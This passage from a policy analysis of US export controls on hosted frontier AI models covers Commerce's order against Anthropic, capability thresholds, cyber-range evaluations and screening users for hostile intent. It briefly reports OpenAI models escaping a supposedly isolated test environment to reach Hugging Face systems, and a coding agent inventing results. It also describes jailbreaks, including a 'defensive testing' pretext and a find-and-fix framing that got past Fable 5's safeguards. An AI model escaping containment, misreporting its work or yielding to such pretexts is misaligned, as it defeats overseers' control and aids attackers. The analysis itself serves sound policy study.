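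The earlier June letter probably covered foreign use of the models as well as transfers of the models themselves. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of organisations that used Mythos 5, which would have been largely pointless if their use had never needed a licence. It is still possible that the earlier letter covered only transfers, in which case Anthropic did more than it had to.

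#### A release to a foreign national is an export

Commerce's legal position is stronger here because BIS has long applied the deemed export rule and, according to the Harvard Law Review, Congress appears to have accepted the practice. The rule would affect an Anthropic engineer on a temporary work visa but not one with a green card, because it does not treat lawful permanent residents as foreigners.

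The rule works best for employees who handle the weights directly. Even there, Rozenshtein points out, it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. The rule barred Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks before Lutnick exempted them.

To apply the rule, Commerce still has to show that the model is technology or source code and that the foreigner has received it. Even if Commerce showed both, a Canadian's use of the model would be an export to Canada.

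#### The military-intelligence clause covers every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians, and did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

Commerce's best reply relies on the word "diversion", since a hosted model is unusually exposed to that risk. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a false name, or pay someone in Singapore to type his questions, without smuggling anything. Lutnick's later letters refer to diversion risks. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern some factual basis, but considers a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

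Almost any product sold worldwide could be diverted, so if that possibility were enough, the list of countries in section 744.22 would hardly restrict BIS at all. Commerce would have a stronger case if it could show that no narrower measure, such as blocking the listed countries and checking everyone else's identity, would work. Anthropic could not have introduced such checks in 90 minutes, but it might have done so in a few weeks.

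The power over emerging technology has no list of countries, but it does have procedural conditions. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not require one. That may be right for letters under section 744.22, but it does not settle whether the government can impose an interim control on emerging technology without such a review.

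#### Sanctions law as an alternative

The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government might have avoided the argument about release by using sanctions law. But the statute behind those sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, contains the Berman Amendment, which bars controls on "informational materials" such as books and films. A model's answers are mostly text, so a court might well treat them as informational materials. The government could reply that Fable 5 is a service that performs tasks, and that working attack code is closer to a tool than to a book.

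The 2018 Act has no equivalent of the Berman Amendment, so the defence does not apply directly to an order made under it. The government therefore had a statute that clearly covers cloud services but protects information, and the 2018 Act, which lacks that protection but whose coverage of cloud services is doubtful.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but did not challenge it in court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company could not recover ground lost to competitors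 during the shutdown.

Legion asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, the emergency powers statute and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The Administrative Procedure Act claim would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. The claim that Commerce had no power over hosted access was probably stronger.

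No court ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and by 7 July the company had dropped its claims (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Future challenges could end the same way. A developer has strong reasons to negotiate, because a lawsuit may take months while its newest model earns nothing, and once the government lifts an order, the developer's customers have little left to sue about. HSF Kramer similarly suggested to its clients that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation.

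### Congress and the staged release of GPT-5.6

Congress could settle much of the argument about hosted access by passing the House version of the Remote Access Security Act. Commerce would no longer need to show that using a model releases it, but it would still have to show that the model is an item and that the department's reasons for restricting a given user fit the law.

Many objections to the June order concerned procedure, and a wider definition of remote access would not address them. The four members of Congress asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other models against that standard, and who would decide when access could resume. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write the standards and the process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued much the same days before the letter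 arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

The government influenced another release without publishing an order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand and limited the release at their request. The company described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

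OpenAI's arrangement was voluntary, as was the pre-release review system that President Trump had created by Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Spencer Fane considers such a system coercive in practice when the government can respond to a refusal with an export order. Kessler's answer to the House committee was consistent with that view. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

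The threat gives developers a reason to cooperate, but the Anthropic case weakens that reason. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet received the order three days after the launch.

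## Which capabilities count as dangerous enough to control

The order to Anthropic named two models without saying how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence. A capability threshold would set that level. Control lists already use thresholds for hardware, such as the total processing performance (TPP) limits for AI chips. A chipmaker can check a chip against these limits from its design, but nobody has an equally simple number for how dangerous a model is.

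### Four ways to set a threshold

A government could base a threshold on the computation used in training, on measured performance at dangerous tasks, on a model's advantage over what is already public, or on officials' judgement of each case. These approaches differ most on hard cases, such as four hypothetical models. The first took little computation to train but is very good at hacking. The second took a great deal of computation and only forecasts the weather. The third can hack but refuses to, and somebody has found a way past its refusals. The fourth is mediocre alone but becomes a good hacker when a user connects it to the right software tools.

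| Model | Training compute | Measured performance | Advantage over public models | Official judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, strong hacker | Escapes | Caught | Caught if no public model matches it | Caught if officials hear of it |
| Costly weather forecaster | Caught needlessly | Escapes | Escapes | Probably escapes |
| Hacker with weak safeguards | Safeguards make no difference | Depends on whether testers switch the safeguards off | Depends on the ability underneath | Depends on how officials rate the bypass |
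| Mediocre model with added tools | Tools make no difference | Caught if testers add the tools | Caught if public models do worse with the same tools | Probably caught after an incident |

Training compute, the measure used in the Diffusion Rule, is useful because a developer knows the figure in advance. The European Union's AI Act also uses it, and presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. But a model's hacking ability also depends on how much computation a user spends running it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on each simulated attack. Performance was still rising at that limit, so a richer attacker can hack more effectively with the same weights. Distillation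 makes training compute a less reliable measure still, because training a student model takes far less computation than training its teacher did.

Performance tests measure dangerous capabilities directly. OpenAI sets one such threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened (well-defended) real-world systems and write working code to exploit them. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. A company can leave words like "many" and "hardened" undefined in its own policy, but a licensing rule would need to define them.

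Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but an attacker who can try a dozen wordings needs only one to work. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British science ministry's summary of two years of testing, says the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found some bypass in every system they tested.

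A model's refusals offer less protection once its weights are transferred, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A sensible rule might therefore require testing a model with its safeguards on before allowing hosted access, and with them off before allowing a transfer of weights.

Tools cause a similar problem, because testers can underrate a model if they test it without them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around a commercial coding agent, told the agent it was doing defensive testing, and used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Most of the tools were unsophisticated and open source. The campaign succeeded against only a few targets, and the operators had to check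 the agent's work because it invented results.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attackers exploited known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary hackers lack, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. A threshold based only on new abilities would miss these improvements.

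The Diffusion Rule also relied on a comparison with public models, exempting closed models weaker than the strongest published one. But under this approach a very dangerous model would escape control once an equally dangerous one was public, so a government still needs a separate measure of danger.

Officials using their own judgement can consider everything the other approaches miss, and they can act quickly, as Anthropic found. But developers cannot predict their decisions, and officials may depend on whoever happens to bring them a problem.

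A government could use training compute to decide which models it must test, and performance on those tests to decide which need a licence. A model trained with little compute but good at hacking would still not need a licence unless someone thought to test it.

### The skill that finds a flaw also repairs it

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both search code for flaws and may then write an exploit, the attacker to break in and the defender to show that the flaw matters and to check the repair. A test of how well a model finds flaws therefore measures its value to a hospital's security team as well as its danger.

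In the final of a competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find flaws that the organisers had planted in software. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws and repaired 43, at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* (2025). DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published on 12 June 2026, the day of the order to Anthropic, describes weekly sessions in which British officials used frontier models to look for unknown flaws in the government's public code.

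A government could draw the line later in an attack, for example where a model takes over a machine or moves from one machine to another. This would spare more defenders, but not the testers companies pay to break into their networks.

### The precedent of intrusion software

Export control officials have already tried to separate attack tools from defensive ones. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spying tools to repressive governments, Wassenaar Arrangement members added controls related to "intrusion software" to their common list. They defined it as software that is designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections on a device, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run outside instructions.

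The members listed the systems and software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself. Doing so would have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone an exporter.

In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a presumption of denial for products that included exploits for unknown flaws. The proposal received nearly 300 comments, many from security companies and researchers. They objected that "technology for developing intrusion software" also describes what a researcher sends a software company when reporting a flaw, which is an explanation of the flaw and often a working exploit. An international company might have had to wait for licences, a delay attackers would not have faced, before sharing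 such a report among its own security staff. Under the deemed export rule, even showing the report to a foreign colleague in the same office could have required a licence.

BIS dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Its delegation included technical experts such as Katie Moussouris, who later read the Amazon report on Fable 5. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and excluded programs that do nothing but install updates the owner has authorized.

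BIS issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original listing. It created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets most of these products go to most countries without a licence. The exception is much narrower for government users in countries of concern, and it does not apply if the exporter knows that someone will use the product on a system without the system owner's permission.

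The negotiators thus narrowed the control mainly by who would receive a tool and why, because the tool's technical description could not distinguish attackers from defenders. Recipient and purpose are harder to establish for a general-purpose model. The same model can explain a flaw, write the exploit and control the compromised machine, and its developer sees only a prompt. A request to find and fix flaws in some code could come from the code's owner or from a thief who has copied it. The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with this kind of request.

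### How testers measure hacking ability

Testers mainly use benchmarks and cyber ranges. A benchmark is a fixed set of separate tasks with a score. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end, which also tests whether it can plan and recover from mistakes. AISI also estimates "time horizons", which measure the tasks a model can complete by how long human experts need for them. It calls these estimates inexact because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

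Cyber ranges have quickly become obsolete. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt, but that none could finish it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

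#### Kimi K3

In July, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, used The Last Ones again to test Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

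The testers first ran ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for each stage of an attack, from triggering a crash to "arbitrary code execution", which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

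The Last Ones is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the goal.

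The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what each model can do rather than what the public could get from it. The distinction hardly matters for Kimi K3, because Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reports. The assessment shows which capabilities were still worth withholding in July, above all the ability to turn a flaw into full control of a machine.

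#### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range called Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design.

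The models began on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords for the company's systems. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. To get in, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

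The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

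Other features of the test probably make its results understate the danger. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, which AISI called "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Governments need that figure to set export controls, since most of the people they want to keep away from a model would be working alongside it.

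#### Where to draw the line on a moving scale

A regulation that named a particular test and pass mark could be useless before it took effect. The Zero Energy test took five months to design and build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a version that uses flaws from the previous three months. Part of the gap may be because the training data included older flaws and their fixes.

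Where a natural threshold seems to fall also depends on the test. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, which suggests a threshold between them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the same two models on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. Astra is clearly better, but these results show no sharp boundary, so a regulator would have to choose a percentage and justify it.

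### Biological capability

Hacking dominates the debate partly because testers can run a whole simulated attack and see whether it works. No responsible laboratory would test a model's biological ability by having someone make a weapon with it, so testers rely on substitutes, such as tests of scientific knowledge and supervised experiments with harmless materials.

The results still matter for controls. According to DSIT's December 2025 summary, advanced systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The finding about non-experts is more worrying, because states with weapons programmes already have experts. There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Anthropic said in September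 2026 it had stopped several possible efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons.

The one official American threshold so far covers only hacking, so it would miss a model whose main danger was biological.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Coverage therefore depends on both measured performance and official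 judgement.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies. Developers of a qualifying model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but industry objected. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

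The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive details of the models in one place would make the government's own systems a target.

The administration finished the framework by 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said his company submitted Astra and found the process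 "productive".

#### Should the threshold be secret?

The best argument for secrecy is that a published test soon stops working, because developers could train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. The gap between Astra's two ExploitBench scores suggests how much familiar material may raise a model's score. Publishing a government test might also reveal unpatched software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses. Publishing the pass mark could help foreign spies identify the models most worth stealing.

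These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules. Schools keep exam papers secret until the day and still publish the syllabus. Without revealing any exploits, the government could explain who decides, which kinds of capabilities count, how a developer can dispute a result and what makes someone a trusted partner.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, since they already work with classified material and do not depend on developers' money, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes public criteria for trusted partners. These changes would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy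 but slow the process.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) focuses more on abuse. It argues that because outsiders can't see the criteria, a president could delay one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the secrecy would make it hard to find out. It describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, but some model will always be the most advanced, whether or not it is dangerous.

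Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle if the government used the same threshold for export licences. Exporters normally classify their own products, but a developer could not classify its model against a threshold it had never seen. The executive order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its result without learning why. Allied governments could not easily copy a secret threshold either. Conner adds that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently did not stop AISI, a British government body, from testing both Astra models with their safeguards switched off.

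## Judging threat and intent, country by country and user by user

Once officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to control, they have to decide whom to keep it from. To assess the risk a recipient poses, they must judge what the recipient could do with the model, what it intends to do, whether it would pass the model on, and whether it can protect the model from theft.

### Four judgements about a recipient

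Suppose a university hospital in an allied country asks for the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that its security team can run it on the hospital's own machines. Officials would judge what the hospital could do by looking at its staff, its computers and how much the model would add to them. They would judge its intentions from its past conduct, its stated purpose and any intelligence they hold. They would look at its owners, research partners and country's export laws to judge whether it would pass the weights on. To judge whether it can keep the weights safe, they would have to inspect its security, and they might find that criminals broke into its network twice last year.

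A hospital may have good intentions but be a bad place to store a model's weights. Officials could offer it hosted access instead. If they feared the hospital would share the weights, they could require a contract and inspections. Hostile intent is the main reason to refuse access altogether, and even then refusal achieves little unless the model would give the recipient a new capability.

The older export control regimes separate these judgements to different degrees. Under the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, members weigh the capabilities and objectives of a recipient state's programme as a single factor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines make a clearer separation, perhaps because nuclear material is an obvious target for theft, and require separate undertakings on peaceful use, physical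 protection and retransfer. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document refers to states whose behaviour causes members serious concern, which is closer to a judgement of intent.

American AI rules have also varied in emphasis. The Diffusion Rule relied heavily on safekeeping, since it offered access to destinations and companies willing to accept security measures, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The conditions for selling H200 chips to China deal partly with onward access, since they require buyers to screen their own customers.

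The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not separate the judgements, and it is unclear who made them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved, and that the decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's evidence to Congress, in which he pointed to CAISI as the source of the evaluation.

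A recipient's limited skill is now a weaker reason to rule them out as a threat. Officials could once assume that a lone hacker lacked the skill to attack many organisations at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each ran sustained campaigns against many victims with Claude's help. The company says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

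A recipient can also do harm without meaning to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment the company believed was isolated and had reached Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's decision to reduce the models' safeguards and its failure to contain them, and object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". An official judging OpenAI's intentions would have found nothing wrong. For the most capable models, an assessment of safekeeping has to cover whether the recipient can stop the model from getting out.

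### Six proxies for intent

Officials can rarely observe intent, so they use proxies that they or an exporter can check and that they expect to go with hostile intent. A rule may depend on the item's destination, the user's nationality, where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, a list of named people and companies, or the purpose the recipient declares. A supplier can also monitor what its users do. The table applies these proxies to four difficult cases.

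| Proxy | Dissident from a rival state, living in an allied one | Allied firm that a rival's company owns | Friendly state with weak security | Hostile group using a domestic account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Admits her | Admits it | Admits it, unless officials add the country because of diversion | Misses it |
| Nationality | Refuses her | Admits most of its staff | Admits it | Misses it |
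| Headquarters | Does not apply | Refuses it | Admits it | Misses it |
| Named lists | Admits her | Admits it, unless the list extends to affiliates | Admits it | Misses it |
| Declared use | Admits her | Admits it | Admits it | Misses it if the group lies |
| Observed behaviour | Admits her | Admits it until it misuses the model | Reveals a stolen account, but not stolen weights | Catches it, perhaps late |

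Nationality is least reliable as a guide to intent when the user is a dissident. The misuse that Anthropic found in 2026 included surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, and a nationality rule would put a dissident in the same category as the officials watching her. Under the deemed export rule, she would count as Canadian as soon as Canada gave her permanent residency, though her intentions would not have changed. The best defence of using nationality is that it can indicate pressure as well as loyalty, since a government may threaten relatives who still live in the country.

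Ownership also indicates a company's exposure to government pressure more than its intent. Companies from countries that Anthropic had barred, including China, kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the law in such countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. Anthropic therefore barred any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. By this reasoning, a subsidiary could be a danger even if its German staff were loyal. The rule would still allow a firm with a 49 per cent Chinese shareholder, even if that shareholder controlled it in practice.

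The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to close that gap for computing power. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters must find out whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from Macau or a D:5 country, according to Holland & Knight. BIS has been less consistent with named lists. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that would have extended restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. Without such a rule, a listed company may be able to buy through a subsidiary with a different name.

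Rules based on where a company is headquartered can also exclude companies from friendly countries. The November rule lets some chip designers qualify as "authorized", which exempts the factories making their chips from a licence requirement. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify because Israel is outside the favoured country groups, so they need separate approval.

The United States has a more precise way of dealing with foreign owners when it protects its own secrets. A wholly foreign-owned company can hold an American security clearance if it accepts measures that keep its parent at a distance, such as plans governing visitors, electronic communications and access to technology. In Holland & Knight's *Everyone Come To Play* (2026), the lawyer Andrew McAllister compares the arrangement to a bubble around the company, using a French parent as his example. Such plans might suit a few important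 users of a model's weights, but officials could hardly negotiate them with every company that wants an account.

The six proxies are little help with a friendly state whose security is weak, because nobody there has bad intentions. BIS treated Malaysia and the four other countries it added in November 2026 as places from which chips might leak. For the United Arab Emirates it combined proxies, exempting only transactions limited to pre-approved organisations from the new licence requirement. With a hosted model, the equivalent weakness is a customer that loses control of its account.

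Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the ShinyHunters data-theft group stole a paying customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software to the provider. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Checks on nationality, ownership or declared purpose would have described the real customer, so the provider could have detected the thieves only from their traffic.

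### Would a country rule have stopped the 2025 espionage campaign?

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations. The campaign is a useful test of country rules because Anthropic's terms of service already barred users in China. The company had also tightened its ownership rule on 4 September, shortly before it detected the campaign in the middle of that month.

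Anthropic has not disclosed where the group registered its accounts. If the operators disguised their location, they could have evaded a government rule based on destination in the same way. If they worked through accounts in a permitted country, the rule would not have barred them. A legal penalty might have made Anthropic check identities more carefully, but the operators were already posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms, and a state-backed group could presumably have produced false documents or paid someone with real ones.

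A ban on all foreigners would have been a greater obstacle, since the group would have needed accounts in American names. It would also have cut off the foreign organisations that use the model for defence. The group's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. But at the campaign's peak it sent thousands of requests, at several operations a second, and this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets, so monitoring behaviour limited the damage but did not prevent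 it.

The country rule may still have been useful. Anthropic can report only on people who got past its restrictions and were later caught, and nobody knows how many others gave up or turned to a weaker model. But determined users still get through. The company's 2026 cases include misuse tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, although Anthropic had barred companies based in the first three countries by September 2025.

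Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic reported in 2026 involved models of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic credits those models' safeguards. The models were also on sale for only part of the period, and attackers may have found older models good enough. If so, an order covering only the newest models would have missed those attackers.

### Rare enemies and imperfect screens

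Because hostile users are very rare, screening users by behaviour can flag far more harmless users than hostile ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model has a million foreign users, of whom 100 are hostile, and a screening system catches 90 per cent of the hostile users but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 hostile users and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 112 of the people flagged would be hostile.

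A ban on every foreigner does far worse on this measure. How well a ban on one rival nationality does depends on how many hostile users hold that nationality. Suppose that 20,000 of the million users are citizens of the rival state, including 60 of the 100 hostile users.

| Policy (invented figures) | Hostile users stopped | Harmless users refused | Hostile share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
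| Refuse everyone the screen flags | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| Ban all foreigners | At most 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ban one rival nationality | At most 60 | 19,940 | 1 in 333 |

The figures for the bans are upper limits because a hostile user can lie about nationality or use someone else's account. Replacing the screen with a total ban would stop at most ten more hostile users and refuse 989,901 more harmless ones, or about 99,000 for each additional hostile user stopped. That might be worthwhile if any one of the ten could cause a catastrophe and had no other way to do it, but a government would have to make that case openly.

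Instead of refusing everyone it flags, a supplier could send all 10,089 cases to human reviewers. If the reviewers were as accurate as the screen and their mistakes were unrelated to the screen's, they would confirm 81 of the hostile users and wrongly accuse about 100 others, so nearly half of those refused would be hostile. In practice the mistakes would be related, because a cover story that gets past the screen might also fool a reviewer.

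The assumed rate of 100 hostile users per million may also be too high. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The company says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, which works out to fewer than ten bans per million, although the count leaves out anyone it failed to catch. With eight hostile users in a million, only 1 in 1,400 of the people the same screen flagged would be hostile. The assumed 90 per cent detection rate is generous for professional spies, so the screen would let through the users officials fear most.

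### Does denial create the hostility it assumes?

Some critics of export controls argue that refusing a country access can make it more hostile. Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. When a state takes steps to protect itself, other states may feel threatened and respond in ways that seem to confirm the first state's fears. If Washington withholds a model from a country that might become hostile, that country's leaders may retaliate, build up their own programme or seek help from Washington's rivals, and American officials may take this as proof that they were right.

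Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Hacking ability nearly meets the second condition, because the same skills can be used to find a flaw and to repair it. A government that wants a model to protect its power grid looks much like one that wants to attack another country's. The intentions of a country that withholds the model are equally hard to judge, because it keeps a tool it could use against the countries it refused.

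The evidence for the objection is suggestive at best. China answered American chip controls with controls on critical materials, as the theory predicts, but a state might do the same as part of ordinary bargaining. After the June order, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and to a British industrial coalition's plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Projects of this size take time to prepare, so the order could have strengthened the case for them but probably did not cause them. Moreover, an ally that wants its own model is hedging, which is much milder than hostility.

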